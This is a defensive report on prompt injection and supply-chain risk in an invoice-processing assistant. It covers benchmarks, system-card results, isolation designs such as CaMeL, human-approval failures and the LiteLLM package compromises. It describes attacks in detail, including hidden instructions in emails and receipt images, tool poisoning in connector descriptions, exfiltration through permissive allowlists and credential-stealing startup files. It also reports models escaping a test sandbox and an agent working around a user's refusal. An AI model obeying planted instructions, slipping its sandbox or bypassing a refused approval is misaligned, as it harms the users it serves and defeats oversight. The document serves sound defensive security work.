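These percentages don't apply directly to a product. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and deliberately didn't study how hard each defence was to break. When they attacked the classifiers, they also gave the search program the classifier's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails invoices to a stranger's accounts department wouldn't see those scores. However, the fraudster might be able to buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it, and an attack that took a lot of computing to find may be easy to reuse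 against every customer. The researchers also tested defences one at a time, mostly as research prototypes, on models that newer ones have since replaced.

Nasr and colleagues' conclusion about method has held up better than any particular figure. They argue that testing can never prove a defence robust. Testers can only try to break it and fail, so the value of a good result depends on how hard they tried. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute NIST, drew a similar conclusion from its early experiments with hijacked agents. It found that evaluations need to be adaptive, even when a new system resists known attacks.

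Adaptive testing makes it harder to compare products. If each model faces attacks that evolved against it, a lower attack success rate could reflect a better model or a less persistent attacker. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) draws on a study of 14 models for a method that is adaptive but isolates one variable at a time. A buyer choosing between two models would keep the task, tools and attacker's budget the same and change only the model.

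### What the model makers report

Model makers publish test results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model. Recent cards show large improvements, though the companies measure different things.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in the company's automated tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The attack success rate fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks. OpenAI also retired two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

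The 0.21% is an average per query. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 for an even chance of success, but the Opus 4.5 figures show that such projections are rough. The source of the attacks matters more. OpenAI trained the model to resist injections using an automated attacker called GPT-Red, and these scores also come from tests using GPT-Red. For jailbreaks, OpenAI generated half of its fixed test prompts with a different attacker that it had kept out of training. A reviewer should ask whether the injection tests had the same separation, because otherwise the model may have trained on the kind of attacks it was tested on. OpenAI also commissioned outside tests from Gray Swan.

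TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that the predecessor's percentages measure successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product. That probability also depends on how many people attack, what they can reach and whether anyone stops them. The same caution applies to Astra's results.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. By the calculation above, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%, and this applies only to attacks like those in the test. The test was also of Anthropic's own software. The invoice assistant's vendor reaches its model through a gateway library and its own code, so the assistant may not have every safeguard that Anthropic's browser agent has.

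On a more general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. These figures can't be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's, because OpenAI's 0.21% is an average for a single attempt, and the attacks and tasks also differ.

The security vendor PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The benchmark uses long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and decides whether an attack worked using fixed checks rather than a model's judgement. PromptArmor sells protection against the risks it measures, so it benefits from finding attacks that others miss. If its claim is right, a perfect score for Gemini 4 Carbon on any other benchmark reflects that benchmark's limits as much as the model's resistance.

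These results show that current models aren't easy targets, but they don't establish that the models are immune. Participants in Gray Swan's competition made more than 272,000 attempts and found successful attacks against every model tested. A casual attacker will now usually fail, but a persistent one may still succeed, so a product needs limits on what a successful attack can do.

### Testing the model or testing the product

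Most of these figures describe a model, sometimes with its maker's own safeguards. Serpa and colleagues, for example, tested bare models. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to extract the secret code from 363 models and succeeded with 296. Another 50 were still pending when the study ended, and the researchers discarded the other 17, so the study doesn't show that any model is safe. The 82% success rate is the share of models from which the agent extracted the code after any number of attempts, so it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. The study does show that a developer shouldn't rely on an instruction in the system prompt to keep a secret.

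A test of the whole product also covers everything around the model, so the result can be better or worse than for the model alone. In the Opus 4.8 browser agent, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.5%. The result can be worse if the product accepts inputs or grants powers that the model's maker never tested.

Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a case similar to the invoice assistant. Kroll, a risk consultancy, tested a retailer's application that reads photographs of receipts, issues refunds, and sends doubtful cases to a person. The testers laid text over the image of an invoice and got the application to approve a refund immediately, without manual review. At an online pharmacy, they got past an injection filter and made the assistant give inaccurate information about drugs.

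Kroll says it completed more than 100 assessments of products with generative AI in 2025 and often found injection vulnerabilities. It sells such tests and gives no success rates, so its cases can't show how common or how easy the attacks are. Still, a single working attack on the refund process showed the retailer that text in a customer's photograph could bypass the person who was supposed to check it, which no system card could have shown.

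A reviewer of the invoice assistant therefore needs a test of the assistant itself, with its own connectors, permissions and approval step. Results for the bare model are a useful supplement because they help a vendor choose between models and indicate what might happen if an attacker gets past a filter. But a vendor that answers a question about its product with the model provider's system card has described only one component.

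### How long a result stays valid

Strictly, a test result applies only to the configuration the testers attacked. Changing the system prompt, adding a connector or moving to a new model can alter the outcome, and rerunning the old tests may not reveal the difference.

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary output tests can miss changes to a system. The researchers altered one part of a system at a time, such as its model, system prompt or tools, and then ran the tests. Simple rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs. A more capable language model, acting as judge, accepted 94.1%, because it was better at recognising correct answers and most of the answers were still correct. In one experiment, the researchers added a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. The altered system made the same decisions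 as the original throughout the ordinary tests, but when the trigger was present, 81% of its outputs were harmful.

One way to check whether a test result still applies is to record a fingerprint of each component, calculated from its contents, and compare the fingerprints later. This detects changes only in the components that were fingerprinted. When researchers changed a setting that controls how random the model's output is, a third of the outputs changed but every recorded fingerprint still matched. Harmless edits also change a fingerprint, so a mismatch is a reason to test again rather than proof of a problem. A test report should identify the model version, system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards so that reviewers can tell whether it still describes the product on sale.

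Models change often enough to make this a routine concern. Anthropic published its results for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and for Opus 4.8 in May, and Opus 5 followed in July. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two more models on 9 November. Their system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A vendor that moved to each new model would have changed the central component of its product several times between two annual audits.

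Attacks also improve over time, so a good result can lose value even if the vendor changes nothing. No single retesting interval suits every product, but a sensible rule is to repeat the tests after any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, and at regular intervals in between with attacks the previous testers didn't use. If the invoice assistant's vendor produces a test from last January, the reviewer should first ask which model the assistant was running then.

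## Which design measures limit the harm from a successful injection?

Some defences against prompt injection make a model less likely to follow an attacker's text, while others limit what the attacker gains if it does. In the invoice assistant, a filter that screens suppliers' emails does the first. An accounting connector that can't send payments does the second, because it still can't send them when an email has fooled the model. Attackers in Gray Swan's competition found a way past every model, so a vendor that relies only on the first kind of defence has nothing to limit the harm when an attack succeeds.

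### Measures that make injection less likely

Model makers can train a model to rank instructions by source. Developers can mark untrusted text or filter the model's inputs and outputs. These measures mostly depend on how a model responds to the attacker's wording, and adaptive attacks defeated most of the published versions.

*Beyond guardrails* (2026), a review by the software company Red Hat, reports gains of 10% to 63% from training a model to rank instructions, depending on the benchmark. Even the best version failed in about one case in 20. Recent commercial models do better in their makers' tests, but another of Red Hat's objections still applies. The model's maker fixes the ranking during training, although the application's designer knows which documents deserve trust.

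A research technique called ASIDE has the application label each token as instruction or data. The model then applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent data tokens, so the same word is represented differently in each role. This comes closer to the separation that protects databases from SQL injection. However, the model needs extra training to use the labels, and Red Hat calls the technique promising but not yet perfect.

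Filters have to be fast, so developers tend to run them on a smaller model than the one being protected. An attacker can then hide an instruction in a puzzle that only the larger model can solve. Filters also lack context. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that the same text may be malicious in one application and harmless in another.

### Permissions, network rules and sandboxes

In its 2026 list, OWASP advises developers to minimise the tools an agent has, what each tool can do and the permissions it holds, Infosecurity Magazine reports. For the invoice assistant, this means a connector that reads supplier records and creates drafts but can't edit the records. The vendor could also have the drafting function accept a supplier number instead of a bank account number. Ordinary code would then fill in the account from the customer's records, so a hijacked model couldn't specify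 a different one.

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a similar product built as a team of five agents. The agent that reads suppliers' emails has no access to the bank, and one agent approves payments while another makes them. seL4, a small operating system kernel with machine-checked security proofs, enforces these limits by blocking any call that an agent has no permission to make. On the AgentDojo benchmark, such limits cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7% with no significant loss in completed tasks. Even when the attacker controlled the agent's code, the kernel blocked 73% of attacks. But the kernel doesn't check whether a permitted call makes sense, so the approval agent can still approve a false invoice.

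Restricting outgoing connections makes it harder to steal data. Developers usually do this with a list of approved domains, and several lists have turned out to be too generous. Willison (2026) describes three cases:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers. Researchers got the agent to upload a user's files there with the attacker's access key, so the files landed in the attacker's account.
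- Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site where anyone can set up an address that records incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list included a domain that had expired, and researchers simply registered it.

In each case the software enforced the list correctly, but the list included a destination where an attacker could collect data. Network rules also don't prevent harm inside the product. OpenAI acknowledges that its Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing requests, doesn't stop an injection from affecting the accuracy of an answer. Similarly, an injection could make the invoice assistant draft a payment for the wrong amount even if the assistant had no internet access.

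A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. Its weak points are the openings the agent needs for its work. Alhindi cites the OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in the package proxy, which was their only route out. Checks at the operating-system level can still add substantial protection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) tested Argus, a system that inspects an agent's actions at that level. Argus stopped attacks at more than 15 times the rate of either of two defences that only changed the prompt, and the agent remained about as useful.

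### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

An agent with few permissions can still misuse the ones it has. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes the stricter principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns that apply the principle to different degrees.

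| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get it to pick the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses its actions before it reads outside data | Change the details of those actions, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about that document |
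| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify a value that the second model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the untrusted data | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence anything that happens before the removal |

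The paper illustrates map-reduce with an agent that collects a month's invoices and emails them to an accounts department. A separate model processes each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can cause that file to be counted as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by sending an invoice.

The invoice assistant needs more than a yes or no. Suppose a clerk types "Process today's invoices", and one of the emails contains a hidden instruction to pay a new account. A map-reduce version could work like this:

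1. Ordinary code fetches the emails and starts a separate model for each one. These models have no tools and can't see each other's emails.
2. Each model fills in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Code rejects any answer that doesn't fit, such as a supplier number that isn't in the customer's records.
3. Code looks up the supplier's bank account and the agreed price in those records.
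4. If the amount matches the agreed price, code creates a draft payment. Otherwise it sends the invoice to the clerk.

The hidden instruction may well take over the model that reads it. That model can then report a false amount or another supplier's number, but the form has no field for a bank account, and the model cannot access the other invoices. The form also makes the system less flexible. If a supplier writes that half the order will arrive in May, the form has no field for that, so a person has to read the email.

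### The same request under CaMeL

CaMeL, a code-then-execute design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, also tracks where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why the plan alone isn't enough. If a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

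With CaMeL, the clerk's request would go through these steps:

1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, extracts the payment details from each and drafts the payments.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. To extract the details it calls a second model, which has no tools. The planning model never sees the answers.
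3. The interpreter tags each value with its source. An account number from an email carries a tag that says so, and any value calculated from it inherits the tag.
4. Before the interpreter creates a draft, it checks the tags against a policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the customer's records, the interpreter blocks the draft or asks the clerk.

The hidden instruction can't add a step, because the program is written before any model reads the email. The instruction can still change the extracted account number, but the policy catches that.

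Someone has to write the CaMeL policy, and that is difficult for invoices. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested CaMeL with policies that required values such as a recipient or an amount to come from trusted fields. The amount on an invoice comes from the supplier, so under that rule the assistant could pay only sums that the customer had already recorded, for example in a purchase order. This would suit a company that issues an order for every purchase, but one that pays for electricity or legal advice by the month would have to loosen the policy or approve those invoices by hand.

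### What these designs cost

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, a similar agent of their own. These are the results with the model GPT-5.2:

| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
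| Randori | 75% | 430 of 432 |

The suite has only 16 tasks, so the completion rates are imprecise, but a second model showed a similar drop when CaMeL's policy checks were on. In about two thirds of the task-attack pairs, the plan would never include the action the attacker needed, so keeping the plan fixed was generally enough to stop the attack. The policy checks matter for the remaining third, but they also block a lot of legitimate work. Randori avoids much of this loss by letting its planner approve the use of a particular untrusted value before the planner reads any outside data.

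Both of Randori's failures occurred when the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Garby and colleagues consider this outside the scope of defences that track where data comes from, because the agent did what its user asked. The invoice assistant's ordinary job is very similar to that task. CaMeL can stop an invoice from redirecting a payment to an unknown account, but it can't verify whether the supplier delivered the goods.

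The researchers also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, if a program changes a variable only when a secret condition is true, an unchanged value reveals that the condition was false but carries no tag.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) showed that protecting each agent separately doesn't fully protect a team of them. One agent can put untrusted text into its request to another, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had it, and 0.0% when the agents also passed untrusted values through a separate channel. The strongest models lost less usefulness than mid-range ones, which suggests that this loss may shrink as models improve.

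*DefenseComposer* (2026) reports less favourable results. CaMeL completed 30% of harmless tasks and used 4.86 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. A lighter combination of two defences completed 77.5% with fewer tokens than the unprotected agent, and only 0.4% of attacks succeeded. A stack of four defences stopped every attack but completed 5% of harmless tasks. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the attack success rate and the share of harmless tasks completed.

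*INFUSE* (2026) reports that a control built on CaMeL's principle for agents that run shell commands produced no measurable security gain. *INFUSE* limits this finding to its own adaptation of CaMeL. Even so, a vendor's calling its design "CaMeL-style" does not show that the design achieves CaMeL's results.

The approach is also harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because the planner has to anticipate what will appear there. The version in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch the plan already allowed.

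### The rule against combining three powers

Many vendors can't rebuild their product around one of these designs, but they can check which powers it combines. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's lethal trifecta into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
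- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should run only with supervision, meaning approval by a person or another reliable check. The rule also covers a diverted payment, which the trifecta does not, because the rule's third property includes changing things. The invoice assistant has all three properties, so under the rule it needs the clerk's approval.

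The rule can be too strict because it ignores how much harm each power could do. Even if the only change the assistant could make were to mark an invoice as "needs checking", the rule would still require supervision. Approving every such mark would take up the clerk's time and prevent almost no harm.

The rule can also be too loose. An assistant that only reads emails and answers questions has two of the properties, but it could still give the clerk a false account number, and the clerk might then send a payment to it. Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers and describes this as a lower-consequence outcome, but it could be expensive in an accounts department. The rule is also limited to one session, so an assistant with a memory can save an attacker's text in one session and act on it in the next.

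Applying the rule to each agent separately is not enough either, because the team as a whole can still break it. In Alhindi's accounts team, the email agent can pass a supplier's text to the invoice agent, which can pass it to the coordinator. Alhindi traced these routes in the file that defines the team's permissions and found unsafe combinations that checking one agent at a time had missed.

### Why people approve dangerous actions

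Meta's rule often leads to a request for human approval, but people review these requests poorly when they are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

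Auto mode, in which a model decides instead, blocked 89% of the same commands. Having a person review every command as well would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product that did well, and its testers weren't protecting their own money. A clerk who checks payments might do better than a programmer who wants to get on with a task. Willison accepts that auto mode beats constant prompts, but notes that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode is also a model judging text, so it belongs with the measures that make harm less likely. Anthropic reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against auto mode in an outside test it commissioned. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of the job.

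User review can fail for reasons besides inattention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Even refusing a request may not stop the agent. A programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, and the agent continued by another route.

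*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving steps one at a time can also hide their combined effect. If the assistant could edit supplier records, a clerk might approve a change of address and bank details in the morning and a routine payment in the afternoon. Each request would look normal, but together they could send the money to an attacker. The paper recommends that an approval request restate what the user wanted and show the combined consequence, and that the approval apply only to the exact action shown.

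For the invoice assistant, the approval screen should show the draft's account number next to the one the customer last paid. Both numbers should come from the accounting system rather than from the model, because a hijacked model can write a reassuring explanation for any payment. The clerk is more likely to read the request if the assistant interrupts only when something has changed.

### Evidence for each measure

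| Measure | What a reviewer can inspect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | The model maker's test results and the vendor's own | Whether the tests cover the current model and the product's real inputs |
| Marking untrusted text | The code that assembles the context window | A source without a mark, such as contract passages |
| Filters | Settings and a log of blocked items | Inputs that bypass the filter, and honest invoices that it blocked |
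| Narrow permissions | A permission list exported from the accounting system | Credentials that allow more than the connector needs |
| Restricted connections | The network rule and a log of refused connections | Approved domains where a stranger could receive data |
| Sandbox | Its configuration and a record of the agent's actions | Openings to other systems, and who maintains them |
| Isolated reading or CaMeL | The permitted output format, the policy file and a log of blocked actions | Any route by which free text reaches the planning model |
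| Human approval | The approval screen and a log of decisions with times | Approvals that took two seconds, and how many planted false drafts the clerks caught |

Some of this evidence is too long to read in full. The complete list of permissions for Alhindi's team is 60,207 lines long, but software generates the system from a short policy file that names each agent's tools and contacts. A reviewer can read that file and check that the running system was generated from it.

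A useful log records which rule an action broke and what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's recorded actions against rules, such as a ban on reading private keys. Each alert identifies the rule and the program responsible. In Alhindi's system, the kernel identifies the calling agent to each tool, so a hijacked agent can't create a log entry under another agent's name.

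An empty log of blocked actions may mean that nobody attacked or that the block wasn't running. The reviewer can find out which by asking the vendor to attempt a forbidden action, such as drafting a payment to an account outside the supplier records, on a test copy of the system, and checking that the system refuses the action and logs the refusal.

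## How do compromised libraries, connectors and skills get into an LLM-based application?

A compromised library runs as part of the vendor's code and has whatever access that code has, whereas a hijacked model can act only through the tools and approval screens the vendor gives it. The best-documented example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway library that gives developers one interface to more than 100 models. It does the same job as the gateway in the invoice assistant. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys.

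### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

Python developers usually install libraries from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone with a project's publishing token, a secret that works like a password, can upload a new version. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. Trend Micro says scanners are dangerous targets because they need broad access to the systems they check, including the settings where developers keep secrets.

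1. In late February, an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's code repository and took a privileged token, according to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and some of the intruder's access survived.
2. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the surviving access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for automated builds, so projects that asked for an older version received malicious code too.
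3. LiteLLM's build script always installed the latest Trivy, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains. The malicious scanner copied the credentials it found in the build system, where LiteLLM kept long-lived release credentials.
4. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Both went straight to the registry, so the source code on GitHub stayed clean.

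The link between Trivy and the upload is still partly an inference. CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* notes that investigators haven't published the exact credential or login that connects the two. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the upload to a token exposed through Trivy, while LiteLLM suspected in its *Security Update* (2026) that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. In either case, PyPI accepted the upload because the attackers had valid credentials.

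In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the part that runs as a server, so it did nothing until a program loaded that part. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file. Python runs code in these files every time it starts, so a developer could trigger the malware by running a script that didn't use LiteLLM at all.

The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and settings that often hold model providers' keys. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If it was running in a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run software together, it also read the cluster's secrets and tried to install a backdoor on every machine.

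The malware in LiteLLM was discovered because of a mistake in its startup file, which launched a second copy of Python that ran the file again and launched a third, and so on. Callum McMahon, a researcher at the AI company FutureSearch, found that his computer had run out of memory, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. He traced the crash to LiteLLM, which he hadn't installed himself. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that a connector in his code editor had brought it in.

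PyPI quarantined both versions that day, which stopped further installations. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, paused new releases and hired Google's Mandiant to investigate. It also compared earlier releases with their source code and found them clean. On 30 March it published version 1.83.0 from a rebuilt release system with isolated environments.

Deleting the package was not enough, because the attackers still had copies of the stolen credentials, which would work until someone replaced them. LiteLLM therefore told anyone who had run either version to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. The invoice assistant's vendor would have had to replace the model provider's key and any mailbox and accounting credentials on the same machine.

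### Why attackers want a gateway, and how it spreads

A gateway is valuable to an attacker because it holds keys to every model provider that a company uses. It also often runs on machines that hold many other secrets. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from the maker of a rival library, argues that compromising this one package gave the attacker "the keys to everything", which overstates what the gateway itself holds.

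LiteLLM is also installed on many machines whose owners never chose it. A dependency is outside software that a product needs, and it is transitive if another dependency requires it. If the invoice assistant's vendor installs a framework for building agents, and that framework requires LiteLLM, the installer will fetch LiteLLM automatically, even though the vendor's own list of requirements doesn't include it. SOCRadar names several popular AI frameworks that require LiteLLM, including DSPy, MLflow and CrewAI.

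The framework's version requirement determines whether the vendor then receives a malicious version. If it specifies "LiteLLM 1.80 or later", the installer normally picks the newest version available. If it specifies exactly 1.80.0, the installer won't install a malicious 1.82.8. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* checked 2,337 PyPI packages that depended directly on LiteLLM and found that 2,054 (88%) had requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

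The vendor can protect itself with a lock file, which records the exact version and a fingerprint of every library, including transitive ones. The installer then rejects any library that doesn't match. LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected by the March attack because its dependencies were fixed to known versions.

PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore versions published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out both malicious releases. But a cooldown can delay urgent security fixes, so the vendor needs a way to make exceptions. It also works only if someone else finds the malware before the cooldown ends, and in March that discovery depended on a bug.

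A reviewer should ask for the lock file and check that it covers the build tools as well as the product. A locked copy of LiteLLM would have protected the vendor in March, but LiteLLM itself was compromised through a scanner that was not part of its product.

### How long it lasted and how many it reached

Sources disagree about how long PyPI offered the malicious versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch puts the quarantine at 11:25 UTC, after 46 minutes. PyPI gives a total exposure of 2 hours and 32 minutes. An NHS Digital alert puts the quarantine at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload.

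PyPI's figure is the most credible, because its staff imposed the quarantine and received the reports that led to it. PyPI says the first report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. That would be 11:58 at the earliest, more than half an hour after FutureSearch says the quarantine began. A company that checked its records for only the first 46 minutes after the upload could miss an infected build.

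The length of the window also explains most of the difference between the early download counts. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 in its longer window. The rates were broadly similar, at about 1,020 a minute for FutureSearch's count and 780 for PyPI's.

In August, the security firm CloudSEK reported that it had obtained about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured from software build systems. It matched the files to more than 2,500 organisations. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack* (2026) explains that these totals "are not a victim count", although many headlines attributed all of them to LiteLLM. A match means that a file probably came from an organisation's systems, and doesn't show that anyone used the credentials in it.

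SOCRadar then examined the dates on 2,188 of the organisations' records. For 2,085 of them (95%), the attackers captured files before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions didn't yet exist. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious version of Trivy came out. Most of these organisations were therefore exposed through Trivy, or at least through something other than LiteLLM.

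| Figure | What it counts | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| 46,996 downloads | Downloads of the two versions in the first 46 minutes | Later downloads |
| More than 119,000 downloads | Downloads before the quarantine, by PyPI's count | How many separate machines or companies were involved, or whether the malware ran |
| 2,054 packages | Packages whose stated requirements allowed the malicious versions | How many people installed them during the attack |
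| More than 2,500 organisations | Organisations matched to captured files from the wider campaign | Whether LiteLLM was the cause, or whether anyone used the credentials |
| 103 organisations | Records in the re-analysis with no activity before 24 March | Organisations that Trivy had already exposed and LiteLLM exposed again |

Nobody has published a reliable number of LiteLLM victims. The 103 remaining records aren't an upper limit, because an organisation recorded earlier through Trivy could also have installed LiteLLM later. The data also came from build systems, so they may leave out developers' own computers, such as the one that crashed at FutureSearch. SOCRadar and CloudSEK both sell security services, but SOCRadar's main finding made the LiteLLM attack look smaller.

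### The second LiteLLM attack

In October 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time the malicious version went through LiteLLM's own release pipeline, which LiteLLM says "built, signed and published" it, so checking the signature would not have protected users.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, which held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full control of every repository, although the platform only needed permission to propose code changes. The attacker used that control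 to steal tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM normally required a special account, tied to a device in its office, to approve each release. That week, to publish fixes faster, it had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version. On 21 October, the attacker pointed the release system at a look-alike repository, started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's.

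An auditor who sampled that release would have found one engineer's name on the request and another's on the approval, as the rule required. The auditor would have discovered that neither engineer had been involved only by asking them. The log also couldn't show that the old master key still worked. A better test of revocation is to try the old key and confirm that the system rejects it.

The new release, version 1.107.0, again contained a startup file that ran whenever Python started (Singh, *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, 2026). An outside researcher reported the release within half an hour, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23 UTC, less than two hours after publication (The Hacker News, *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens*, 2026). The official container images, which had been safe in March, were also malicious.

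*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could reach. That leaves a company very little time to learn of an attack and replace its keys.

LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification at the time of the March attack, according to TechInformed, so a buyer who relied on those claims would have had no warning.

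### Ordinary flaws in AI software

Trend Micro concluded from the March attack that "AI security is still just software security". The LiteLLM attacks support this fairly well, since the attackers stole tokens and tampered with packages without needing to fool a model.

An attacker may not even need to tamper with a library, because its developers can introduce flaws by accident. LiteLLM's security notices from 2026 describe several that would be familiar to any web developer:

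- An SQL injection in the code that checks users' access keys affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6.
- A crafted web request could bypass the login check on some servers.
- Someone with a valid key could run commands on the server through the feature that adds connectors.
- When a customer's own safety filter returned the whole request, LiteLLM wrote access keys to its logs.

The SQL injection flaw affected versions including 1.83.0, the clean release LiteLLM published after the March attack. Keeping to one known version protects a vendor from malicious updates, but it also preserves that version's flaws until the vendor upgrades. A reviewer should therefore ask how the vendor learns of security notices and how quickly it acts on them, as well as whether it uses a lock file.

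These notices cover one widely scrutinised package, so they don't show which flaws are most common in AI software generally. Trend Micro's conclusion applies better to libraries than to connectors and skills, which can do harm through the text they give the model.

### Connectors that carry instructions

If a connector's maker adds hostile instructions to a tool description, those instructions enter the context window every time the application offers the tool. The security firm Invariant Labs named this attack "tool poisoning" in April 2025.

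Invariant demonstrated this with a connector that adds two numbers. Its description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, including a login key, and pass their contents along with the numbers. The code editor showed the user a simplified request to add two numbers, while the model received the full description. In another demonstration, instructions in a malicious connector's description made the model redirect emails that it sent through a different, trustworthy connector, and the malicious tool did not have to run for this to work.

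Suppose the invoice assistant's vendor adds a currency converter. The converter's code might be harmless and its network access blocked, but its description could contain an instruction for the model to report a false total on certain suppliers' invoices. A tester who planted attacks only in emails would miss this instruction. A design that keeps emails away from the planning model would still expose it to the description, because that model needs the list of tools.

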